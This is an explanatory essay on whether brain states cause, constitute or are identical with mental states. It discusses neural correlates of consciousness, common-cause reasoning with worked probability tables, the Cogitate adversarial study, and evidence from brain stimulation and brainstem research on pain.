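# Do brain states cause mental states? Correlation, identity and the limits of the evidence

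## What could explain the match between brain states and mental states?

The mind–body problem is the problem of how mental states, such as pains, beliefs and intentions, relate to the physical states of the brain and body. Its modern form owes most to René Descartes, who held in the seventeenth century that mind and body are different kinds of substance that nonetheless act on each other. Most philosophers no longer believe in a separate soul, but the problem remains. Neuroscientists can show that particular mental states go with particular patterns of brain activity. The conclusion many people draw, that the brain causes the mind, is one of several possible explanations for this match.

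Suppose a woman sprains her ankle. Let M be her pain and N the neural state that accompanies it, and suppose that M and N always occur together in people with healthy brains. She decides to fetch some ice, limps to the kitchen and opens the freezer. If asked why she opened it, she would mention the pain. The trip to the freezer comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), which uses it to illustrate how readily people credit mental states with physical effects.

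### The neural correlate of consciousness

A neuroscientist would call N the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) for this pain. An NCC is the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given experience under normal background conditions. An experience here is a mental state considered in terms of how it feels. The biologist Francis Crick popularized the term in his 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, according to *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (Fink, 2016). Crick suggested that a person sees red "if and only if" certain neurons behave in a certain way, which would make the neural activity necessary as well as sufficient for the experience.

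The usual definition now comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who dropped the claim of necessity in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). If N were necessary for M by definition, nobody could feel this pain after other neurons had taken over from damaged ones, or with a silicon implant in place of lost tissue. Whether anybody could is a question for experiment. The definition includes the word "smallest" because the activity of the woman's whole brain is also sufficient for her pain. That activity is equally sufficient for her hearing the stair creak and seeing the banister, and it will probably never recur exactly, so it can't pick out what goes with pain. The background conditions include whatever any experience requires, such as blood flow to the brain and activity in the brainstem systems that keep a person awake.

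N stands for whatever neuroscientists studying pain find. In the late 1990s, Christof Koch, Crick's longtime collaborator, bet Chalmers that researchers would discover the neural correlates of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in June 2023, according to Information Philosopher's *Neural Correlates of Consciousness*.

Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, point out that Crick stressed that he meant "correlate" as an ontologically neutral word, one that carries no commitment about what sort of thing an experience is. A researcher who uses it reports that a certain experience accompanies certain neural activity. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, explain that the field needs such a word because some scientists are physicalists and others are dualists. Physicalists (older writers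 say materialists) hold that mental states are physical or made up of what is physical. Dualists hold that mental states or properties are distinct from physical ones and not made up of them. If the definition of a neural correlate of consciousness presupposed either view, the whole research programme would depend on that view being true. Owen and Guta quote Koch as saying that experiences will have physical correlates on any of these views. They find the same attitude in the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who in 1938 encouraged neurologists to look for the mechanism associated with consciousness "without undertaking responsibility for the theory of consciousness".

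They also argue that "sufficient" should mean sufficient given the laws of nature, not logically sufficient. If a description of N logically entailed M, a researcher could deduce what the woman was feeling from the description alone. In practice, the researcher has to scan her brain and also ask her.

Neutral wording has proved hard to maintain. Crick and Koch (2003) themselves used a causal phrase when they described the NCC as the minimal set of neuronal events that "gives rise to" some aspect of a conscious percept. In *Consciousness*, a review of a book by Koch, the philosopher John Searle (2005) divided their project into three stages: find the correlations, test whether they are causal, and develop a theory of how the causation works. On that plan, the only question about a correlation is whether it is causal. Koch himself promised less, denying in a 2004 mock interview in the Caltech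 magazine Engineering & Science that discovering the NCC would solve the mystery of consciousness.

### Correlation, causation, constitution, identity and supervenience

Two variables correlate to the extent that their values vary together, measured on a scale from −1 to +1. Almost any two variables correlate slightly in some sample, as *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* notes, so scientists report only the correlations that pass a threshold. The correlation between lightning flashes and thunder passes it easily, but the flash does not cause the thunder. An electrical discharge causes both, by making the air glow and by heating it so fast that it expands explosively.

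In causation, one thing brings about another. Striking a match causes it to light through a series of chemical reactions. The striking and the flame are separate events, and some matches fail to light when struck.

Constitution is the relation in which one thing makes up another without causing it. For example, H2O molecules make up the water in a glass. Chemists who noticed that water and H2O always occur together concluded that the water is nothing more than the molecules, rather than looking for a process by which the molecules cause it.

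Identity means that one thing has two descriptions. A teenager who walks out of a shop with a lipstick she has not paid for has shoplifted and broken the law in a single act. Her shoplifting did not cause her lawbreaking, because it *was* her lawbreaking. Shoplifting and lawbreaking are still different kinds of act, since drivers who speed also break the law. Theories of mind likewise differ over whether the identity holds only between particular events or also between kinds. Token identity is only the claim that each particular mental event, such as one woman's pain this morning, is some physical event. Type identity is the claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain of this sort is N wherever anyone has it.

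Identity and constitution are closely related, and writers often use "constitution" loosely for both. But identity holds in both directions (if M is N, then N is M), while constitution holds in only one. For example, the molecules make up the water in the glass, but the water does not make up the molecules.

Mental states supervene on physical states if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Similarly, the face in a newspaper photograph can't change unless some of the dots of ink change. The strength of the claim depends on what "can" means. A dualist may accept nomological supervenience, the claim that under the actual laws of nature nobody's experience could change without a change in the brain, but hold that under different laws it could. A physicalist typically makes the stronger claim of metaphysical supervenience, that it could not do so under any possible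 laws. Both claims describe a pattern without explaining it, which is why, as the philosopher Uriah Kriegel observes in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, more recent philosophers often treat supervenience as a symptom of some deeper connection.

### Kriegel's six explanations

Kriegel treats the mind–body problem as a case of inference to the best explanation, a common form of scientific reasoning. If two things correlate and one hypothesis explains the correlation better than its rivals do, that hypothesis is plausibly true. For example, someone who sees that matches light when people strike them infers that the striking causes the lighting. Reasoning the same way about the pain, we might conclude that N causes M.

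Reverse causation explains some correlations. Kriegel's example is Tucson, Arizona, which has the largest concentration of people with asthma in the United States although its desert air is supposed to be good for them. People with bad asthma move there for the air; the air does not give them asthma. The corresponding hypothesis about the brain is that the mental state causes the brain state with which it correlates. Or the two might share a cause, as the flash and the bang do. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God arranged minds and bodies at the beginning of time so that their histories would always agree, which makes God's will the common cause.

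Constitution could also take three forms. N might make up M, as molecules make up water. M might make up N, as idealists hold when they say that physical things, including brains, are ultimately made up of experience. Or something more basic might make up both, forming pains in one combination and neurons in another. Kriegel pairs each of the six explanations with a position in metaphysics. The last column of the table adds some better-known positions that his pairing does not distinguish.

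| Explanation | Position in Kriegel's scheme | Where other positions fall |
|---|---|---|
| N causes M | Naturalistic dualism: experience is distinct from the brain but depends on it by natural law | Epiphenomenalism; interactionism about sensations |
| M causes N | Some non-naturalistic dualism: experience runs free of the brain and steers it | Interactionism about decisions and intentions |
| A third thing causes both | Certain quantum theories of consciousness | Parallelism, including Leibniz's version |
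| N constitutes M | Physicalism that accepts the existence of experience | Type identity; token identity; non-reductive physicalism |
| M constitutes N | Idealism that accepts the existence of brains | Some forms of panpsychism, on which experience underlies all physical properties |
| A third thing constitutes both | Some versions of Russellian monism: the basic properties of the world are neither mental nor physical | Some forms of neutral monism, a view that goes back at least to Spinoza |

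Kriegel acknowledges the missing distinctions in a footnote. One of them concerns what, if anything, M causes. "N causes M" leaves that open, and two kinds of dualist disagree about it. According to epiphenomenalism, physical states cause mental states, but mental states have no physical effects. The woman limps to the freezer because of N and the neural states that follow it, and her pain contributes nothing. According to interactionism, mental and physical states cause each other, and the pain helps to move her. An interactionist can also explain different correlations in different ways. The injured body produces the pain, but when the woman decides to get up, the decision may come first and alter her brain. Interactionism therefore appears in two rows of the table.

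The row in which N constitutes M also needs to be split in two. Identity theorists think that M and N are one state. Non-reductive physicalists think that mental properties necessarily supervene on physical properties but are not identical with them. On their view, being in pain is a different property from being in N, but anything in N must be in pain. Kriegel's "constitution" covers both views because both deny that pain is anything over and above the physical.

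The table leaves out some positions. Eliminative materialists deny that experiences exist, and George Berkeley denied that anything physical does, so neither view has two things to correlate. Someone could also accept the correlation as a brute fact that has no explanation, which Kriegel thinks is even more mysterious than Leibniz's appeal to God. In *On Mind-Brain Relations*, the philosopher Colin McGinn points out that philosophers borrowed the relations of causation, composition and identity from the physical world, where people can often check them by observation. For example, someone could watch Clark Kent change his clothes and fly off as Superman. With pain and the brain, observers find only the correlation. McGinn suspects that the real relation may resemble none of the familiar ones, and that people may lack the concepts to grasp it.

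### Two questions about causes

"The brain causes pain" can mean two things. It can mean that N, the neural state that accompanies the pain M, brings M about. It can also mean that earlier events in the nervous system bring about later mental states. Polák and Marvan, following earlier writers, call the first relation vertical and the second horizontal.

Philosophers' stock example of an identity between a mental state and a neural one, "pain is C-fibre firing", shows how easily causation and identity get mixed up. C-fibres are sensory neurons that project to the spinal cord. When the woman sprains her ankle, their firing helps cause her pain, but it happens before the pain and outside the brain. Polák and Marvan place the true correlate further along, in a central pain system that probably includes parts of the prefrontal cortex and the front half of the insular cortex. Other neural events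 follow the pain, such as those that lead her to say "ow". All of these events correlate with the pain. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, warns that not every neural correlate of an experience is part of what makes up the experience.

An identity theorist answers no to the vertical question and yes to the horizontal one, which preserves all the everyday causal claims. A cause and its effect must be distinct, so if M is N, N cannot cause M. But the firing of the C-fibres causes N, so if M is N, it also causes M. Likewise, if M is N and N helps to send the woman to the freezer, then her pain helps to send her there.

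Velmans (2002), in *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?*, sorts these everyday claims into four kinds, since the cause and the effect may each be physical or mental. Each kind has a branch of medicine that relies on it. A psychiatrist who prescribes a drug expects a physical cause to have a mental effect, and a psychotherapist who talks to a patient expects a mental cause to have a mental effect. As an example of a mental cause with a physical effect, Velmans cites a 1988 study of patients who had had wisdom teeth out. Treatment with an impressive ultrasound machine reduced their pain and swelling, whether or not the machine was producing ultrasound. An identity theorist can accept that the patients' expectation of relief reduced the swelling, because on that view the expectation is a brain state and brain states act on the body. An epiphenomenalist has to attribute the effect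 to the brain state that accompanies the expectation.

| Position | Does N cause M? | Do earlier neural events cause M? | Does M have physical effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No: M is N | Yes | Yes: the effects of N |
| Non-reductive physicalism | No: N makes M up | Yes | Yes, according to its defenders |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes | Yes, by way of N | No |
| Interactionism | Yes, for a sensation such as pain | Yes, by way of N | Yes |
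| Parallelism | No | No | No |

Some well-known statements about the brain are hard to classify because it is unclear which question they answer. Searle describes consciousness as "caused by brain processes and realized in the brain". If he means that earlier brain processes cause a later brain state that realizes the experience, a physicalist can fully agree. If he means that the same brain state both causes the experience and realizes it, Polák and Marvan would object that a state cannot cause something it is identical to.

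## Why does correlation not show which causes which?

When two events keep occurring together, most people suspect a causal connection. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this suspicion precise in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to his common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both.

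In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a small theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020), the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill on 80% of the bad nights and 10% of the others, so over 1,000 nights each is ill on 170. If the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on the same night about 29 times, but this happens 73 times.

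The bad food "screens off" one illness from the other. If we know only that the leading lady is ill, we have some reason to expect that the leading man is ill too, but once we know whether the food was bad, her illness gives us no further evidence about his. In symbols, if C is the common cause of A and B, then p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C), and the same equation holds when C is absent. C must also make A and B each more likely.

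The principle therefore allows three explanations of a correlation, the three causal ones on Kriegel's list. Identity and constitution are missing because the principle applies only to distinct events. For example, anyone who types "Lewis" also types "Lew", but typing "Lew" is part of typing "Lewis" rather than a cause of it.

Two things can also be correlated without a common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 2001 that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other. Similarly, a volunteer's skin could grow sore over an hour while the scanner's signal drifted upwards for unrelated reasons. Neuroscientists therefore try to remove slow trends from their recordings before looking for correlations.

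### One table, four explanations

Suppose the woman's ankle has healed and she volunteers for an experiment. Researchers touch her forearm 1,000 times with a probe that is just hot enough to hurt about half the time. On each trial, they scan her brain for N, and she presses a button if she feels pain (M).

| | Pain | No pain |
|---|---|---|
| N present | 480 | 20 |
| N absent | 20 | 480 |

If N and M were unrelated, each cell would hold about 250 trials. The correlation is 0.92, so chance is not a serious explanation, but at least four others fit the data.

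Perhaps N causes the pain. N occurs on 500 trials and produces pain on 480 of them (96%). On the other 500 trials, something else hurts her on 20 (4%).

Perhaps the pain causes N. She is in pain on 500 trials, and N follows on 96% of them. On the 500 painless trials, N occurs for some other reason 4% of the time. The direction can be reversed even when the numbers are not symmetric, because in any such table the proportion of trials with both N and M equals both p(N) × p(M | N) and p(M) × p(N | M). Here, both products are 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Researchers can therefore describe any such counts as the effect of N on M or of M on N.

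Perhaps a third event causes both. A strong burst of C-fibre firing might produce N and, separately, the pain, M. Suppose the burst occurs on half the trials and gives N and M each a 98% chance of occurring. On those 500 trials, both occur about 480 times (500 × 0.98 × 0.98), and each occurs alone about 10 times. If N and M each have a 2% chance without the burst, neither occurs on about 480 of the other 500 trials, and each occurs alone on about 10. The totals match the table to within half a trial per cell.

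Or perhaps N and M are one state, which the scanner and the woman's button presses both detect. If the state occurs on half the trials, and each method is right 98% of the time independently of the other, both are right on about 960 trials and they disagree on about 40. The arithmetic is the same as for a common cause, because the one state causes both readings.

Nothing can be present without itself, so the 40 mismatches refute identity, but only if the researchers can rule out mistakes by the scanner and by the woman. If better instruments made the mismatches disappear, identity would fit the new table perfectly, but so would a law of nature by which N always causes M, or one by which M always causes N.

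Measuring a third variable sometimes reveals the direction of causation. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. The two faults may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. This pattern is distinctive of two causes with a shared effect. Other causal structures are harder to tell apart. Y is said to screen off X from Z when X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three structures that fit this pattern equally well: X causes Y, which causes Z; Z causes Y, which causes X; or Y causes both.

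Suppose the researchers also measure how strongly the C-fibres fire. If the firing causes N and N causes the pain, then on trials with N, stronger firing should not make pain any more likely. If the firing causes the pain and the pain causes N, then on trials with pain, stronger firing should not make N any more likely. If N and the pain always occur together, both predictions must hold, whichever causes the other. Only trials with one but not the other can distinguish the two predictions, and there are just 40 of those, which may all be measurement errors.

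### Prerequisites and consequences

Researchers can also change N, for example by stimulating the brain, but much of the evidence about neural correlates comes from recordings. The usual method, contrastive analysis, compares trials on which people report an experience with trials on which they do not, while keeping the stimulus as constant as possible. For example, researchers may show a picture so faint that participants see it only half the time, or show each eye a different picture, so that what the person sees switches back and forth although neither picture changes. Unconscious processing should happen on both kinds of trial, so whatever differs between them ought to be the correlate of the experience.

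Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) argue in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* that the difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials includes more than the correlate of the experience. Some of the difference consists of prerequisites, which help determine whether the experience occurs. For example, the brain's electrical rhythms rise and fall about ten times a second, and whether someone sees a faint stimulus depends partly on when in the cycle it arrives. This activity differs between seen and unseen trials even though it occurs before the stimulus appears.

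Other differences are consequences of the experience. Certain neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, fire only when a patient recognizes a picture. Their firing matches the patient's reports so closely that researchers can tell from the neurons alone whether the patient recognized the picture. But people who have lost this region still have experiences from moment to moment, although they can no longer form memories of them. A table for these neurons could show at least as strong a correlation as the one for N, and they would still not be the neural correlate of seeing the picture.

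Timing does not separate the three kinds of activity cleanly. The memory neurons respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, well within the period in which researchers look for the correlate. A prerequisite may also continue while the experience lasts. Aru and colleagues recommend varying the prerequisites and consequences separately to find out which differences remain. In a 2011 experiment by Lucia Melloni and others, participants rated how visible a stimulus was in a noisy image. Sometimes they saw it because the signal was strong, and sometimes because they knew what to expect. An early difference between seen and unseen trials, at around 100 milliseconds, disappeared when participants knew what to expect. A later difference, after about 300 milliseconds, appeared only when they had to store something new in working memory. That left a difference at around 200 milliseconds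 as the best candidate for the correlate.

This approach has not settled where the correlate is. When Lau and Passingham (2006) compared seen and unseen trials on which people performed equally well, activity differed only in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. But Tse and others (2005) did not require participants to report what they saw, and found the difference in visual areas at the back of the brain and not in the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal activity might be part of the correlate, or it might come from judging and reporting.

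All these efforts concern the horizontal relations, in which one event leads to another over time. If researchers removed every prerequisite and consequence, they would be left with N, but they would still face the vertical question of how N relates to M at a single moment. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, call N the neural substrate of the experience. They define it as the brain events that directly caused the experience (epiphenomenalism), reflected it (dualism) or were identical with it (materialism). This definition is as neutral as Crick's word "correlate", because no step in the procedure depends on which option is true.

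Searle holds that there is overwhelming evidence that neurobiological processes cause all conscious states. The physicist Henry Stapp, an interactionist, replies in *Searle's "Dualism Revisited"* (2008) that this evidence consists of correlations and "is unable to reveal what is causing what". A person's previous mental state might also contribute directly to the present one. Stapp cites brain-imaging studies in which people follow instructions to rethink their feelings, and their reported intentions correlate with later brain activity. He takes these studies to suggest that intentions may influence the brain. But his own objection applies here too, since an identity theorist would count the intentions as brain states.

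### The Cogitate study

The Cogitate Consortium, whose members include Koch and Chalmers, made the largest recent attempt to narrow down the candidates for N. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collect and analyse the data.

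According to integrated information theory (IIT), one of the two theories, consciousness is the intrinsic ability of a network of neurons to influence itself. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to the other, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a widespread network, in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters call the amplification "ignition".

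The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few targets, so half the pictures in any block of trials were irrelevant to their task. This helped the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing a picture from activity that goes with using it. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

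The researchers first tested which areas carry information about what a person sees. They could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using those in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%, so both theories passed that part. But with electrodes and fMRI, the researchers could tell which way a face was turned only from activity at the back of the brain. MEG gave a weak prefrontal result that may have leaked from elsewhere. Participants plainly saw which way the faces were turned, so GNWT's supporters need to explain why the prefrontal cortex carried so little information about it.

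The second question was what happens in the brain while someone keeps looking at a picture. IIT's supporters predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasts as long as the picture does. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes there recorded such activity, though this was enough for the prediction to pass. However, information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. GNWT's supporters predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the pair of bursts. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same method detected such pairs in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues consider this the most serious result for GNWT.

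The most serious result for IIT was that areas specialized for faces or objects synchronized only briefly with early visual areas. Its supporters had predicted that the synchronization would last as long as the picture was visible. The researchers had just 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, so they may have missed some synchronization. GNWT's prediction of brief synchronization with the prefrontal cortex also failed on the measure that both sides had agreed on, although it succeeded on a second, exploratory one. The consortium declined to name a winner.

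Suppose every prediction of IIT had succeeded and every prediction of GNWT had failed. Neuroscientists would have good reason to look for N at the back of the brain. An identity theorist would say the experience is the activity there, while an epiphenomenalist would say the activity causes the experience, and both would expect exactly the same recordings. If GNWT had succeeded instead, the same choice would remain for activity at the front. IIT does include a claim about what consciousness *is*, but Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. They tested proposals about where and when the relevant activity occurs in the brain.

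### Doubts about the search for correlates

In the Cogitate study, which did not aim to find neural correlates, participants could see every picture clearly, so there were no unseen trials for comparison. This made it harder to blame failed predictions on weak signals, but some of the activity may have reflected the processing of a picture rather than the experience of it. A preprint from late 2026 makes this concern more pressing. According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), it found that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks the image. If so, researchers who can identify a picture from someone's cortical activity cannot assume that the person is seeing it at that moment.

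Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) had already described the field as being in an "uneasy stasis" in *Consciousness science*. They cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 7% of experiments on theories of consciousness were designed to test more than one theory. Only 15% of experiments produced results that challenged a theory.

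People disagree about what has gone wrong. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, both members of the Cogitate team, blame the common assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. They suspect that experience is more uneven. If they are right, a participant who looks at a face for a second and a half may not experience it throughout, and researchers should not expect the correlate of that experience to last that long. This would be a problem with M that better brain scanning could not fix.

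By contrast, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says the main problem lies in the measurements. Several theories imply the same activity in the same areas, so neither finding that activity nor failing to find it can single out one theory. For example, some rivals of GNWT also hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so the Cogitate results count against them too.

More detailed recordings may help with N. The Cogitate data did not include the activity of single neurons, which researchers can study more freely in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice. But the animals cannot describe what they see, so the researchers will have to infer M from behaviour.

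## What do experiments that change the brain show?

The volunteer's 1,000 trials fitted four explanations because the researchers observed N without controlling it. They controlled the probe, but heat on her forearm acts on the C-fibres and, through them, on everything later in the chain, including N, the pain and anything that might cause both. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* (Havlík, Hlinka and colleagues, 2023) raises the same difficulty about experiments in which researchers change what a participant sees. They manipulate sensory input rather than the brain itself, so the activity they record could share a cause with the experience or be an effect of it.

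### Setting N by the toss of a coin

Suppose the researchers now have a device that can switch N on or hold it off. They use the same probe at the same temperature, but toss a coin before each trial, switching N on for heads and holding it off for tails. This is an intervention on N, which means the device can affect the pain only through N. The coin toss replaces N's usual causes, so the pain can't have switched N on, and a burst of C-fibre firing is now as likely on trials without N as on trials with it.

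When an experiment changes the brain, the four explanations no longer predict the same result. Let p(M | do(N)) be the probability of pain when somebody sets N, and p(M | N) the probability of pain when somebody only observes N.

If N causes the pain, it should do so no matter what turns N on, so p(M | do(N)) is still 0.96. The woman should feel pain in 480 of the 500 trials with N on and in 20 of the 500 with N off.

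If the pain causes N and N doesn't affect the pain, the device doesn't affect the pain either. She should still feel pain on half the trials, whichever way the coin lands. Mckilliam (2024) gives an everyday parallel in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*. A watch may read 5 p.m. whenever the pub opens, but turning the watch forward won't make the pub open early.

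If a burst of C-fibre firing causes both, the burst still occurs on half the trials, and pain occurs on 98% of those trials and 2% of the others. The probability of pain is therefore (0.5 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.5, again regardless of how the coin lands.

If N and the pain are the same state, switching on N is switching on the pain. The researchers know what they have done to N, so the scanner's errors no longer matter. The only remaining source of error is the woman's button presses, which are right 98% of the time.

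| Explanation | Pain reported with N on (500 trials) | Pain reported with N off (500 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| N causes M | 480 | 20 |
| N is M | 490 | 10 |
| M causes N | 250 | 250 |
| A third event causes both | 250 | 250 |

The small gap between 480 and 490 can't show whether N causes the pain or is identical to it, because someone who thinks N causes the pain could attribute half the original mismatches to scanner errors and so also predict 490. But if her pain follows the coin at all, the last two explanations are wrong.

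### Stimulating awake patients

No such device exists, but surgeons have been using a cruder one for almost a century. Between 1928 and 1947, Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 people during surgery for epilepsy, to find the areas they should avoid cutting. The surface of the brain has no pain receptors, so the patients could stay awake and Penfield could ask them what they experienced. One of them saw a star coming closer when he stimulated the occipital lobe, which processes vision. Earlier physiologists had stimulated the brains of monkeys, but as *A little history goes a long way* points out, they could only speculate about whether the monkeys experienced anything.

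Patients who know that a surgeon is stimulating their brain may report what they expect to feel. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, guarded against this when they stimulated the insula, a part of the cortex in a deep fold at the side of the brain. Their 50 patients already had electrodes in place to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers accepted a report only if the sensation occurred with real but not sham stimulation, recurred when they repeated the stimulation, and grew with the current. About half of the 342 electrode pairs produced sensations that met these criteria. When patients felt something on one side of the body, it was on the side opposite the electrode 99.2% of the time, which matches how the nerves run. Expectation would be unlikely to produce that pattern. In a preprint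 from August 2026, *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, sham stimulation of two other regions also rarely had an effect.

Some changes to the brain have very specific effects on experience. Mckilliam describes a 2014 study in which Rangarajan and others stimulated the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, while patients looked at faces. The faces looked different to the patients during stimulation, but the rest of their experience stayed the same. Damage to the same area can impair people's experience of faces while sparing much of their other perception.

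Stimulation can also produce something like an intention. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes seven patients whose brains were stimulated while they were awake during surgery. According to the British Psychological Society, the team stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three patients and the premotor cortex, towards the front, in the other four. Parietal stimulation on the right side gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them want to move their lips or talk. With more current, they believed they had moved or talked, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one man who first felt a desire to lick his lips and then, after a stronger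 pulse, thought he had spoken and asked what he had said.

Premotor stimulation had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. One flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, and told the surgeons he had felt nothing.

The experiment had only seven patients, and the two regions were stimulated in different people. Still, it separates wanting to move from moving, which normally go together, and shows that people can feel they have moved when they haven't. The kind of urge also seems to depend on which site is stimulated. In 1991, Itzhak Fried found that stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary actions, produced urges that felt irresistible and alien, whereas Desmurget's patients described theirs as ordinary wanting. None of Desmurget's patients reported deciding to move, which is different from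 wanting to.

Stimulating many sites on the cortex produces no effect that patients notice. Fox, Shi and colleagues stimulated 1,537 sites in 67 patients and collected the patients' reports (*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, 2020). The network a site belonged to strongly predicted whether stimulation would have an effect and what kind. Effects were common and simple in networks with a single function, such as vision, and rarer and more varied in networks that support abstract thought.

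A site may matter to experience even if stimulating it produces no response. Parvizi and colleagues got no response from 81 of 93 sites at the front end of the insula, yet this region became active when people had to notice a rare picture and stop themselves from clicking. An electrode drives many neurons at once, in a rhythm that may not resemble their normal activity. Perhaps some experiences need a pattern that electrodes can't imitate, or activity in several places together.

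Most of these patients had epilepsy or tumours, which is one reason researchers would like to stimulate healthy brains from outside the skull. Havlík and colleagues recommend a technique that sends weak currents between many electrodes on the scalp and aims them at a chosen area. If the currents can be aimed precisely enough, volunteers could take part in something closer to the coin-toss experiment. But Miller warns that with existing methods, researchers often don't know whether the current excites or inhibits neurons. Miller also warns that the current spreads to unintended areas and that participants can sometimes tell it is on.

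### Pain, anaesthesia and the brainstem

Pain seems to be an exception to what Penfield found. Stimulating the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds, but it almost never hurts them, even in areas that are active during pain. The neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron conclude that pain, and the basic feeling of being a conscious self, may arise in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. On their view, the cortex evolved to supply information to a brainstem that was already conscious. Their paper, *Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, appeared in The Neuroscientist in August 2026. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, and other journalists reported the argument in November. An earlier paper, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (Baron and Devor, 2022), also cites the rarity of pain among the sensations that warn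 people of an epileptic seizure.

If they are right, researchers who look for N in the cortex are searching in the wrong place. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a 2012 study by Mazzola and others, in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients caused pain (1.4%). All 60 were in one region, the back of the insula and the fold of cortex next to it, which Penfield could hardly reach. Parvizi and colleagues, who put many electrodes in that region, produced pain or heat at 56 of their 342 electrode pairs (16%), although some of those sites gave only warmth. Fox and colleagues left the insula out of their survey, as *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* notes, so their map can't settle the question.

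"Almost never" is therefore true of the cortex as a whole but misleading about the insula. That does not refute Devor and Baron, because current applied to the insula might cause pain by activating the brainstem. Evidence from brain damage gives them some support. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with two other regions that many researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain, still felt pain and found it unpleasant. It also describes other patients with damage to the insula, some of whom became less sensitive to pain and others more. Children born without most of the cortex may recognize familiar people and behave as though they feel pleasure or pain, but as Starr observes, behaviour alone can't establish that they feel anything.

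Damage to the brainstem has much more drastic effects. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reports that Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper could remove large areas of cortex, even a whole hemisphere, from patients under local anaesthetic without ending consciousness. Injuries to the upper brainstem ended consciousness at once. In 2001, Devor's laboratory injected minute doses of anaesthetic into one small area of the brainstem in rats, and the animals became as unresponsive as under a general anaesthetic.

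General anaesthesia is the most familiar proof that changing the brain changes experience. A surgeon can cut into a patient who feels nothing, and the patient may feel pain when the drug wears off. But the drug removes all experiences at once and affects much of the brain, so we can't use it to identify the correlate of any particular experience. Mckilliam compares interventions of this kind to cutting the mains supply to a house, which turns off the radio but also the television and the fridge. Changing the fusiform gyrus is more like turning the radio's volume knob, which is more informative because each position gives a different loudness and doesn't affect the fridge.

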